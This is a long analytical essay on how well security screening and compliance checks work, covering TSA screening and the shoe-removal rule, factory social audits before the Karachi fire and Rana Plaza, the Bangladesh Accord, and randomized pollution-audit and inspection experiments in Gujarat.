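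Jeffrey Price, who teaches aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told Newsweek that Schneier gives passengers too much credit. They may not realise that a hijacking is under way, and the next attackers could bring guns or explosives instead of knives. A cockpit door cannot stop a bomb in the cabin. It can also protect an attacker, as in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

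Engineers can measure how much force a door withstands, but not how many hijackings it has prevented. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller therefore compared layers of aviation security by cost and benefit. In a simple version of the method, a measure is worth having if

$$a \times r \times L > C$$

where *a* is the number of successful attacks expected each year without the measure, *r* is the share of them that it would prevent, *L* is the loss from one attack and *C* is the measure's yearly cost. Dividing *C* by *r* × *L* gives the break-even rate, which is how frequent attacks would have to be for the measure to pay for itself.

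As of 2015, air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, cost more than $800 million a year, according to Roth. Suppose that an attack would cost $100 billion and that marshals would prevent 5% of attacks. Marshals would then break even if there were otherwise one attack about every six years. If reinforced cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and prevented half of attacks, they would break even at one attack every 1,250 years. These numbers are invented, apart from the cost of the marshals, but Stewart and Mueller similarly estimated that reinforced doors were good value for each life saved and that air marshals were not.

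The method's main weakness is that nobody has measured *r*, the share of attacks that marshals prevent. If marshals prevented half of attacks, perhaps by deterring them, the break-even rate would be about one attack every 60 years. The value of *r* also depends on other security layers, since a marshal adds less once the cockpit door is locked. The method is more useful for showing what a supporter of a measure has to believe than for proving that the measure works.

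### Shoe removal

In December 2001, Richard Reid boarded a flight to Miami with explosives hidden in his shoes. Passengers and crew overpowered him before he could set them off. The TSA made shoe removal compulsory in 2006, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*, and from 2013 it exempted members of PreCheck, a scheme for vetted travellers. The rule became a common subject of jokes about airport security. Schneier still lists it among the measures that don't make anyone safer.

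On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the rule requiring passengers to remove their shoes at screening. The department said the change would shorten waits and that newer technology and other layers of security would maintain standards, according to CBS News' *TSA’s “shoes-on” policy faces pushback from prominent Senate Democrat*.

The inspector general's covert testers soon found a problem. On 26 August, Roth's successor, Joseph Cuffari, sent Noem an urgent warning, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. His final report, which followed in November, is classified, and press accounts of it differ. CBS News reported that TSA scanners could not screen shoes effectively, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said this only of "some of the" full-body scanners, in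 a passage quoted by Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*. The difference matters because an attacker has a harder task if most scanners can screen shoes and he cannot tell which ones.

If the reports are right, the old rule made up for body scanners' inability to see into shoes. Shoes that passengers took off were X-rayed with their bags, but shoes they kept on would pass through such a scanner unexamined. Passengers who laughed at the rule could not have known this, because the government doesn't publish what its scanners miss. Whether a measure feels pointless or reassuring is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it works.

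The department's spokespeople called the inspector general's report misleading and said that officials had taken all the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They also cited more than 1,000 covert tests as evidence that the change had not made airports less safe. The number of tests is weak evidence by itself. To support the claim, testers would have to hide threats in shoes and compare how often screeners found them under the old and new rules. It would also matter who ran the tests, given how much local teams had overstated detection a few years earlier.

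Noem told Congress under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that Cuffari wrote to the TSA on 4 March 2026 that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. The department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. According to Duckworth's letter, the TSA's acting head testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it, but the agency missed the January deadline for a formal response.

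Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Noem in March 2026, kept the policy. He told a House hearing that the TSA had never put travellers at risk (Stepheny Price, Fox News, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). His claim is hard to reconcile with press reports of the audit, although only people with access to the classified results can judge how large the added risk was.

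Even if the gap was real, the rule may not have been worth its cost. Suppose that taking off shoes took each of 1.8 million daily passengers 20 seconds, or 10,000 hours a day in total. If an hour is worth $30, that is about $110 million a year. If the bombing of an airliner would cost $10 billion, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one bombing about every 90 years. That is a fairly low requirement, and a measure that annoys millions of people could meet it.

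The old shoe rule could also fall short because an attacker who cannot use his shoes may hide the explosive somewhere else. The 2015 testers got through with items that weren't in their shoes, including the fake bomb on a tester's back. Other routes avoid the checkpoint. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that auditors found some workers at about 20 airports had kept active security badges for months despite disqualifying notices. The old rule also didn't cover everyone. Passengers in PreCheck lanes kept their shoes on, and Roth complained in 2015 that the TSA was sending random members of the public through those lanes without assessing their risk.

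Requiring passengers to remove their shoes improves safety more when the rest of the screening works well. If screeners would catch nearly everything else, checking shoes could stop an attack, but if they miss most things, it mainly changes where an attacker hides the bomb.

### Deterrence when attacks are rare

Defenders of the TSA argue that its main benefit is deterring potential attackers at the checkpoint, which covert tests don't measure. Schneier has long accepted part of this argument, because someone caught with a gun is arrested as well as losing the gun, so screeners need only a decent chance of finding it. After the 2015 tests, however, Schneier (2015) wrote in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* that a 95% failure rate was bad because "you can build a plot around sneaking something past the TSA".

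How far a given failure rate undermines deterrence depends on the plot. If *n* people each carry a weapon and screeners detect each one with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

| Chance of detecting one weapon | One attacker | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly the 2015 result) | 4% | 15% |
| 20% (roughly the 2017 result) | 20% | 59% |
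| 50% | 50% | 94% |

After the improvement reported between 2015 and 2017, a lone bomber would still have had good odds of getting through screening, but a team of four would have gone from probably all getting through to probably having at least one member caught. Attackers have to guess these odds, and a headline about 67 failures in 70 tests could encourage them. That is a reasonable argument for keeping test results secret, but secrecy also prevents voters from telling a good checkpoint from a bad one.

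The best historical evidence that screening deters attackers comes from the early 1970s. The federal government introduced universal screening of passengers and carry-on bags in January 1973, and hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Jeffrey Price uses this comparison to argue that even primitive screening deterred attackers. Hijackings had been common for several years, so the fall is unlikely to have been chance. But in February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to punish or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Cuba, so screening alone does not explain the fall. Many of those hijackers also hoped to survive, whereas a suicide bomber has less reason to fear prison, although he may still fear being stopped.

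Attacks on American airliners are now so rare that the same comparison is of little use. Suppose that without screening there would be one successful attack every ten years on average, and that screening halves the rate. The chance of going 25 years without a successful attack would then be about 29% with screening and 8% without it. Such a record would be only modest evidence for screening, and cockpit doors, intelligence work and more combative passengers could also explain it.

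The way attackers plan provides limited evidence about whether screening deters them. Reid hid the explosive PETN in his shoes, and the man who tried to bomb a flight on Christmas Day 2009 carried a device with no metal in it. Metal detectors are poor at finding either, which suggests that plotters take screening into account. It doesn't show how many gave up or chose a different target, such as a train. The prohibited items that screeners find are no better a measure of deterrence. The TSA told Newsweek about a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter, but nobody knows whether either discovery prevented an attack.

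At the TSA's 25th anniversary, Schneier and Jeffrey Price disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Schneier prefers federal screeners to poorly paid private ones and objects mainly to particular rules, such as those on liquids, small blades, laptops and photo ID. Price says screening is "not security theater", but he sees some value in a little theatre and wants newer tests. Roth criticised the TSA's performance as harshly as anyone, but still thought every passenger needed some screening, because intelligence agencies had not known about 17 of the 19 hijackers in 2001.

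Much of the remaining dispute is about which procedures help screeners find weapons. Covert tests could measure this. Testers could carry the same items through randomly chosen checkpoints with and without a given rule, then compare the detection rates. The Department of Homeland Security could have tested the shoe-removal rule this way in July 2025 by ending it at some airports first, but it ended the rule nationwide immediately.

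## Factory audits before the Karachi fire and the Rana Plaza collapse

Clothing brands rarely own the factories that sew their clothes. Since the 1990s, many brands have written codes of conduct for their suppliers and relied on outside companies to check that factories follow them, through inspections known as *social audits*. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, and in April 2013 the collapse of the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka killed more than 1,100. Social auditing firms had assessed factories in both buildings not long before. The auditors in Karachi were supposed to look for the hazards that trapped people in the fire, but the company that audited at Rana Plaza said its audit was not meant to cover the hazard that caused the deaths there.

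### How a social audit works

A typical code bans child labour and forced labour and sets rules on pay, working hours, and health and safety. Either the brand or the factory hires an auditing firm, and the factory usually knows the date of the visit in advance. Auditors walk through the building, read payroll and attendance records, and interview managers and workers. They list the violations they find, and the factory gets a corrective action plan. Auditors may check its progress on a later visit. The report goes to the client and often to the brands that buy from the factory, but workers rarely see it.

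Much of an auditor's work consists of filling in a checklist. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied one of the world's largest social auditing companies, whose health and safety checklist had 28 yes-or-no items. Eight covered toilets, eight the work floor, seven emergency preparedness and five fire safety. Blocked or locked exits were one item, as were inadequate first-aid supplies. None of these groups covered the strength of the building.

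A factory with several weeks' notice can tidy up before the auditors arrive, and workers may not speak freely when interviewed on the premises. Suppliers who want a certificate without paying for improvements also have a reason to look for a lenient auditor, according to ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by human rights lawyers in Berlin. Brands add to the problem by demanding both low prices and good conditions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* notes that purchase contracts enforce price, volume, delivery date and quality, while brands treat the code of conduct as separate from the contract, so a late shipment may hurt a supplier more than a bad audit.

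### The Ali Enterprises fire

Ali Enterprises held a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions written by Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit organisation in New York. SAI leaves inspections to certification companies, which a related body, SAAS, accredits. One of these, the Italian company RINA, passed the Karachi audit to a Pakistani firm called RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited. The *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the labour rights network Clean Clothes Campaign, dates the audit to June and July 2012 and the certificate to 20 August, about three weeks before the fire on 11 September.

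Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building. A federal investigation found that the factory had no fire alarms, that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked and that grilles covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. The factory had registered only 268 of its workers for social security, which was another warning sign. Survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about their working conditions.

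Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* that SA8000 covered nine areas, including health and safety. Short and colleagues call the locked exits and barred windows clear violations of the standard. The standard was therefore adequate on this point, and the failure was in the evidence or in how the auditors interpreted it. Labour groups later said in a complaint that the audit report described several safe escape routes and enough firefighting equipment.

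RINA told Just Style (2018) that the factory complied with SA8000 when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards suggested conditions had changed. This could be true of the exits, because a manager can lock a door the day after an inspection. It is a less convincing explanation for an illegal mezzanine, which takes longer to build. If the exits were open in July and locked in September, the audit was accurate but of little use to the workers, who needed the exits to stay open after the auditors left.

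Outsiders cannot settle the question because RINA has refused to publish the audit report, citing legal reasons. Walsh and Greenhouse reported that two inspectors visited the factory, but the labour groups alleged in 2018 that no one from RINA or RI&CA had ever been inside. If the groups are right, the certificate was closer to fraud than to ritual verification.

The cause of the fire is also in dispute. *German court rejects Pakistani KiK lawsuit* (Shams, 2019) reports that KiK, the German discount retailer that bought most of the factory's output, called the fire an act of terrorism. A Pakistani court sentenced two men to death in 2020 for setting it, but the Supreme Court overturned their convictions in June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt, the newspaper Dawn reported. Arson would not explain why so many people couldn't get out. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths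 in London, simulated the fire on a computer and concluded that hundreds of people could have survived if someone had found and corrected the safety faults.

No court has ruled on whether the audit was negligent. Four Pakistanis sued KiK in Dortmund, but the court dismissed their case in January 2019 because they had sued too late, and it did not examine the facts (ECCHR, *Regional Court in Dortmund dismisses Pakistanis’ complaint against KiK*, 2019). By then KiK had agreed to pay $5.15 million in long-term compensation, on top of $1 million in emergency relief. Italian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the certification, but the attempt to hold RINA accountable in an Italian court failed, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Families affected by Ali Enterprises factory fire*.

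The families also used a weaker procedure under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that follow the guidelines have national contact points, which can mediate and make recommendations but cannot order anyone to pay. RINA took part in mediation in Rome in 2019 and then refused to sign the settlement, according to the OECD. RINA also blocked publication of the conciliator's report. The Italy National Contact Point (2020) recommended "a humanitarian gesture without any implication in terms of liability" and better checks in high-risk countries. RINA (2021) replied that it was arranging scholarships for children at Pakistani schools.

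SAI's reforms were more practical. It temporarily suspended new certificates in Pakistan, arranged unannounced fire safety inspections of its certified factories there, and banned the subcontracting of audits in the country. RINA says that SAAS also revised the standard, particularly on fire safety.

### Rana Plaza and the limits of the audit

Rana Plaza had eight storeys and housed five garment factories. Cracks appeared in the structure the day before it collapsed. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning.

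The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, a few months earlier for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a business association whose members use a common code and audit procedure. Complainants said the auditors had missed child labour and violations of workers' freedom to organise, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). TÜV Rheinland replied that it had followed the BSCI's procedures and that these did not cover fire and building safety.

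This is a better defence than RINA's. A social auditor who reads payrolls and interviews machinists isn't trained to judge whether columns can support eight floors. That takes an engineer with drawings, concrete tests and load calculations. But Clean Clothes Campaign says TÜV Rheinland's report described the building as being of "good construction quality". If so, the auditors vouched for something they say was not part of their job.

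If an audit does not cover a building's structure, passing it is no evidence that the building is sound, but a brand or worker told only that the factory passed may not know this. An honest auditor would have stated prominently in the report that no one had checked whether the building was safe.

A narrow scope can also protect the auditor. Survivors and relatives sued the Canadian retailer Loblaw and the inspection company Bureau Veritas, which had audited Loblaw's supplier in Rana Plaza. An Ontario court dismissed the case in 2017, partly because Bureau Veritas had agreed to audit working conditions and not the building's structure, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2018. In Germany, campaigners complained about TÜV Rheinland to the BSCI and then to the German National Contact Point. The case ended with the German Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Final Statement of the German National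 Contact Point* (2018), which says the mediation "helped spark a constructive discussion" about social audits.

### What affects the number of violations reported

Two disasters cannot show how well auditors usually perform. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The factories' products included clothes, accessories, electronics and toys. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different teams' audits of the same factory instead of comparing good factories with bad ones. They used regression to adjust for other differences, such as the year and the number of auditors.

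The comparison is fairly convincing because the company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. If it had sent its best auditors to the worst factories, they would have found more violations simply because there were more to find. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, and the table shows how that number varied with the audit team, who paid and the type of visit.

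| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more in-house courses | About 1 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

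Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, although each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Interviews may partly explain the gender result, because most workers in these factories were women, and auditors told the researchers that these workers spoke more openly to other women. The data cannot show whether female auditors also found more violations by themselves or were stricter about recording what they found.

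Who paid for the audit had the effect that critics of social auditing would expect, but at about 8% it is too small to explain how a team could miss locked exits, missing alarms and an illegal floor in one building. That figure is an average, however, and could include a few audits in which the auditor overlooked almost everything. Brands nearly always decided who paid, so the effect is unlikely to come from factories with few violations choosing to pay for themselves. Even so, the experiments with pollution auditors in Gujarat are a stronger test of whether payment matters.

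The study's main limitation is that it counts reported violations and has no independent measure of the real ones. If every team missed half the locked exits, comparing teams would not reveal it. The count also fell with repeated visits, and was 2.8 lower at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Factories may have repaired faults, or managers may have learned what auditors look for. Backchecks would help to distinguish these explanations.

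### The Accord on Fire and Building Safety

Shortly after Rana Plaza collapsed, a group of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. The Accord began with 40 companies and had 220 by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Its checks differed from social audits in almost every respect.

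The Accord sent engineers to examine the structure, wiring and fire safety of each factory. It published their reports with a list of repairs and a deadline for each repair. Engineers then returned to verify the work. An owner who kept missing deadlines got a series of warnings, and eventually every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from the factory. Brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs.

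Brands' duties under the Accord were legally binding, and unions could take a brand to arbitration. In January 2018 one brand, unnamed under the terms of the settlement, agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair its suppliers' factories. Factory owners also had a strong reason to make the repairs, because a factory can survive losing one customer but might close if it lost all the Accord's brands at once.

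By November 2017, the Accord put progress on repairs at 80% across more than 1,600 factories, as FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reported. About 95% of factories had removed lockable exits, the hazard that trapped workers in Karachi. RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives the figure for June 2026 as 81% of 156,325 findings at 1,773 factories. ("RMG" stands for ready-made garments.)

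The percentage can stay flat while engineers verify tens of thousands of repairs. Factories move, add floors and replace machines, so continued inspections will keep finding hazards. The later figure includes 60,413 hazards that inspectors found after their first visit. The two figures also may not be calculated in quite the same way.

The figure is also a poor measure of how many factories are completely safe. More than a decade after the collapse, The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported that only 665 of 1,800 factories had dealt with all the hazards found in their first inspection. A factory that has corrected 49 of 50 faults counts as 98% complete, even if the remaining fault is a missing sprinkler system.

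Most of this evidence comes from the programme itself, although anyone can look up an individual factory's report. Independent studies give less direct evidence. The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and found that conditions improved more in the garment industry after the collapse. That result combines the effects of the Accord, government reforms and the Alliance, a similar scheme run mainly by North American brands. In an experiment with 84 of the Alliance's supplier factories, the economist Laura Boudreau found that enforcing a law on safety committees increased compliance and modestly improved some measures of safety. Neither study measures how many deaths the Accord's repairs prevented. The absence of a collapse as bad as Rana Plaza since 2013 is also weak evidence that the repairs worked,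 because such collapses are very rare.

### Owners' objections and the move to local control

Factory owners complained that they had to pay for expensive repairs while brands kept pushing for lower prices, and that a foreign body was doing the work of the Bangladeshi state. In 2018, in a case brought by one owner, the country's High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. A compromise in 2019 gave the Accord time to hand over to a local organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over its staff and inspections in June 2020. Manufacturers, brands and unions each hold six of the 18 seats on the RSC's board.

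The change gave factory owners a say in the body that inspects them, which could weaken that body. Progress stalled at first. The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left* reports that about 1,000 factories were behind schedule at the handover, and that 1,039 still had work to do more than a year and a half later. The pandemic was at least partly responsible, since inspectors visited fewer factories. The brands' legal obligations survived the handover, and the brands renewed them in 2021 and 2023.

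Industry leaders now complain that the RSC has too few staff, is slow to return for follow-up inspections and keeps adding items to the list. The RSC's own figures support the complaint about delays. In June 2026 factories had completed or reported 88% of repairs, but inspectors had verified only 81%, which left roughly 11,000 repairs unchecked. The complaint about new items is weaker, because new hazards can be as deadly as old ones.

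Accord inspections were much stricter than the audit at Rana Plaza, but they also left out a serious hazard. They did not cover boilers, which were the government's responsibility. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory near Dhaka, and killed 13 people. Accord engineers had inspected the factory, and it had finished all its fire and structural repairs except for the sprinklers, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*.

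The Accord responded by starting a pilot programme for boilers, which are now part of regular inspections. By June 2026, RSC inspectors had examined 3,128 of the 4,007 boilers in the programme and found critical defects in 641. Owners had since repaired about half of these, and the rest were shut down, some permanently. Less urgent work is far behind. Factories had completed or reported 73% of all boiler repairs, but inspectors had verified only 13%.

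The agreement is still in force. At the end of September 2026 it covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord, the Amsterdam-based body that now oversees it. A sister agreement covers Pakistan, and its members renewed it in February 2026.

Factories that don't supply these brands remain outside the programme. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people. International Accord's *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025) says that, to the organisation's knowledge, no member brand had listed either site as a supplier. On 3 December 2026 another boiler exploded on the third floor of a garment factory in Gazipur and burned nine workers, four of them critically. Xinhua's *9 injured in Bangladesh factory boiler explosion* (2026) does not name the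 factory, and the cause was not immediately known.

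## The pollution audit experiments in Gujarat

Short and colleagues could count only the violations that factory auditors reported, so they could not tell how many the auditors missed. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two experiments in Gujarat, India, that provide much firmer evidence. In the first, they changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting plants. In the second, they doubled the rate of government inspections. Both times they picked the plants at random, so the remaining plants made a fair comparison group.

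### An audit that nobody trusted

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates roughly 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's inspections were failing, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the experiment hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board.

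The court had foreseen some of the ways to cheat. Audit teams had to include people with scientific and engineering degrees and renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these rules had not made the audits credible. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and some auditors charged as little as $200, but taking and analysing all the samples cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them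 mostly as a formality. Industry had gone to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did nothing with them. The audits were a nearly pure case of ritual verification, although they no longer reassured even the people involved.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

The audit experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The ordinary system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the board made four changes for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

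- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out backchecks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

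To score accuracy, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant *p*:

$$\Delta_p=\frac{\text{audit reading}_p-\text{backcheck reading}_p}{\text{standard deviation of backcheck readings}_p}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the results for water and for air separately, then averaged the two. A negative score meant the auditor had reported less pollution than the backcheckers found.

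Pollution changes from day to day, and the typical backcheck took place ten days after the audit, so even an honest auditor's readings would seldom match the backcheck exactly. But some would be higher and others lower, and over many plants the differences would mostly cancel out. If the backchecks are usually higher, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors of those plants had not known that anyone might repeat their readings, so these visits measured how accurate audits were without the reform.

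### What the backchecks revealed

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but backcheckers found that 59% did, so at least 52% of plants passed the audit and failed the backcheck. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range.

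Accurate readings can also bunch just below a limit. Plants may spend only as much on filters as they need to comply, or a captured regulator may set the limit at a level that most plants already meet. In either case the backcheck readings would have bunched there too, but they were widely spread. They also included more very low readings than the audits did, so the audits concealed clean plants as well as dirty ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting narrow compliance by default was cheaper than sampling and documenting a very low reading.

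Temporary cleaning by the plants is another innocent explanation. It may account for some of the gap between audits and backchecks, but it cannot explain why the gap shrank so much when the auditors' incentives changed. Plants knew their audit dates, so they could have run their filters that day and switched them off before the backcheckers arrived unannounced. RINA defended its Karachi audit in a similar way, saying that conditions changed after its auditors left. But plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, and their auditors reported far more violations.

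| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, in backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of audit readings within the limits over backcheck readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Readings within the limits in the final pollution survey, all pollutants | 57% | 60% (the difference could be chance) |

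The third row shows the main measure of false reporting, which fell by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported too many readings just under the limit, so some false reporting remained.

The reform changed how individual firms reported and did not simply attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems, and they were less likely to report compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. These firms are also unlikely to have lacked the skill or equipment to measure pollution properly, since they did so when they had a financial incentive.

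### Pollution fell at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers ran a final survey of pollution in both groups. The colleges that had done the backchecks took most of the samples. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was an estimated 0.05 standard deviations lower, which could easily be due to chance.

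Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste, that would be about 60 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. The average reading at these plants was 191, and the legal limit was 30. A plant could therefore make a large reduction and still break the law, which helps to explain why the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

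Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth or so of the pollution range. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much more likely to bring these penalties for an extreme polluter than for a plant slightly over the limit.

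The estimate depends partly on very high readings from a few plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the average fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants. The fall in false reporting is much better established than the size of the fall in pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, says that plants cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%, which overstates the reform's effect on air pollution.

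The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because their estimate of the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### Why the experiment cannot say which reform worked

The experiment measured the combined effect of several reforms, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending plants' payments to their auditors. The auditors also got a higher fee, an assigned client, backchecks and eventually a bonus for accuracy, and every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately. The experiment therefore does not prove that auditors should not take money from the organisations they audit, though it is often read that way. It is still better evidence on that question than the comparison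 of factory audits by Short and colleagues.

The researchers also doubted that any one part of the reform would work alone. If the board had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money, or shared it with the plant, and gone on inventing readings. If it had only added backchecks, auditors could still have used a reputation for leniency to find clients. Random assignment alone would have left fees too low to pay for the samples, and a plant could still have bribed the auditor it was assigned.

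The bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been drifting downwards, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus took effect. There was no similar jump in the ordinary system. The bonus probably made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. The backchecks may also have improved accuracy on their own. After backcheckers visited a plant in the ordinary system, its audit firm's later reports on other plants in that system seem to have become more accurate, perhaps because the firm realised that those reports might be checked too.

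### Doubling the number of inspections

While the audit experiment was running, the same economists worked with the board to test the board's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) asked whether plants would obey pollution limits more often if inspectors visited more often. The sample was 960 plants in three districts, according to J-PAL's summary of the design, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers selected 481 plants for extra visits and left the other 479 to be inspected as usual.

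Board inspectors were supposed to visit every plant a minimum number of times a year but lacked the staff to do it. The experiment paid for the missing visits at selected plants. Each of these plants received one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. Inspectors could not choose where to make these extra visits. The selected plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others.

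Doubling the inspection rate, with the extra visits assigned at random, raised plants' compliance with pollution limits "only slightly". This is about as direct a test as exists of the belief that more checking improves performance, and the result counts against that belief. Auditors' dependence on plants for their fees can't explain the result, because the inspectors were government staff with the power to start proceedings.

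The economists' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on plants they suspected of being very dirty. Half of all plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose, and extreme violators were the ones it punished. A plant found to be 20% over the limit is in violation, but it will probably receive no more than a letter or a citation.

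Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of plants are extreme polluters and that inspectors, following their suspicions, reach one on 30% of the visits they choose. A hundred chosen visits find 30 cases, and another hundred random visits find only 10 more. Doubling the number of inspections raises the number of serious cases found by a third, and some of the additional cases may be plants that inspectors had already caught.

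To estimate the value of the board's choices, the economists fitted a mathematical model of its decisions to the experiment. In the model's simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because the model assumes that the board chooses visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. A corrupt inspector might instead visit the plants most likely to pay a bribe. Still, the finding that the board's chosen visits found more extreme violators does not depend on the model, and it suggests the board used its discretion fairly well.

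Random selection therefore helped in one experiment and was a handicap in the other. A plant that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so removing that choice makes the report more truthful. But inspectors can use local knowledge when they choose which plants to visit, and that knowledge is lost when plants are selected at random. The extra visits in the inspection experiment were assigned at random, so the results do not show that all extra visits are useless. The economists concluded that the board had poor information about pollution, so better information could make the visits it chooses more effective.

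The two results are consistent. Neither more honest audits nor more frequent inspections raised the share of readings or plants within the limits by much. The audit reform reduced pollution because it gave the board more truthful reports on plants it was willing to punish severely.

### How far the results apply

Both experiments took place in one Indian state, and the audit experiment lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues warned in 2013 that the gains might fade, for instance if backcheckers began to collude with auditors. They also excluded the largest plants from the audit experiment, and a multinational with its own laboratory might respond differently from a medium-sized textile mill.

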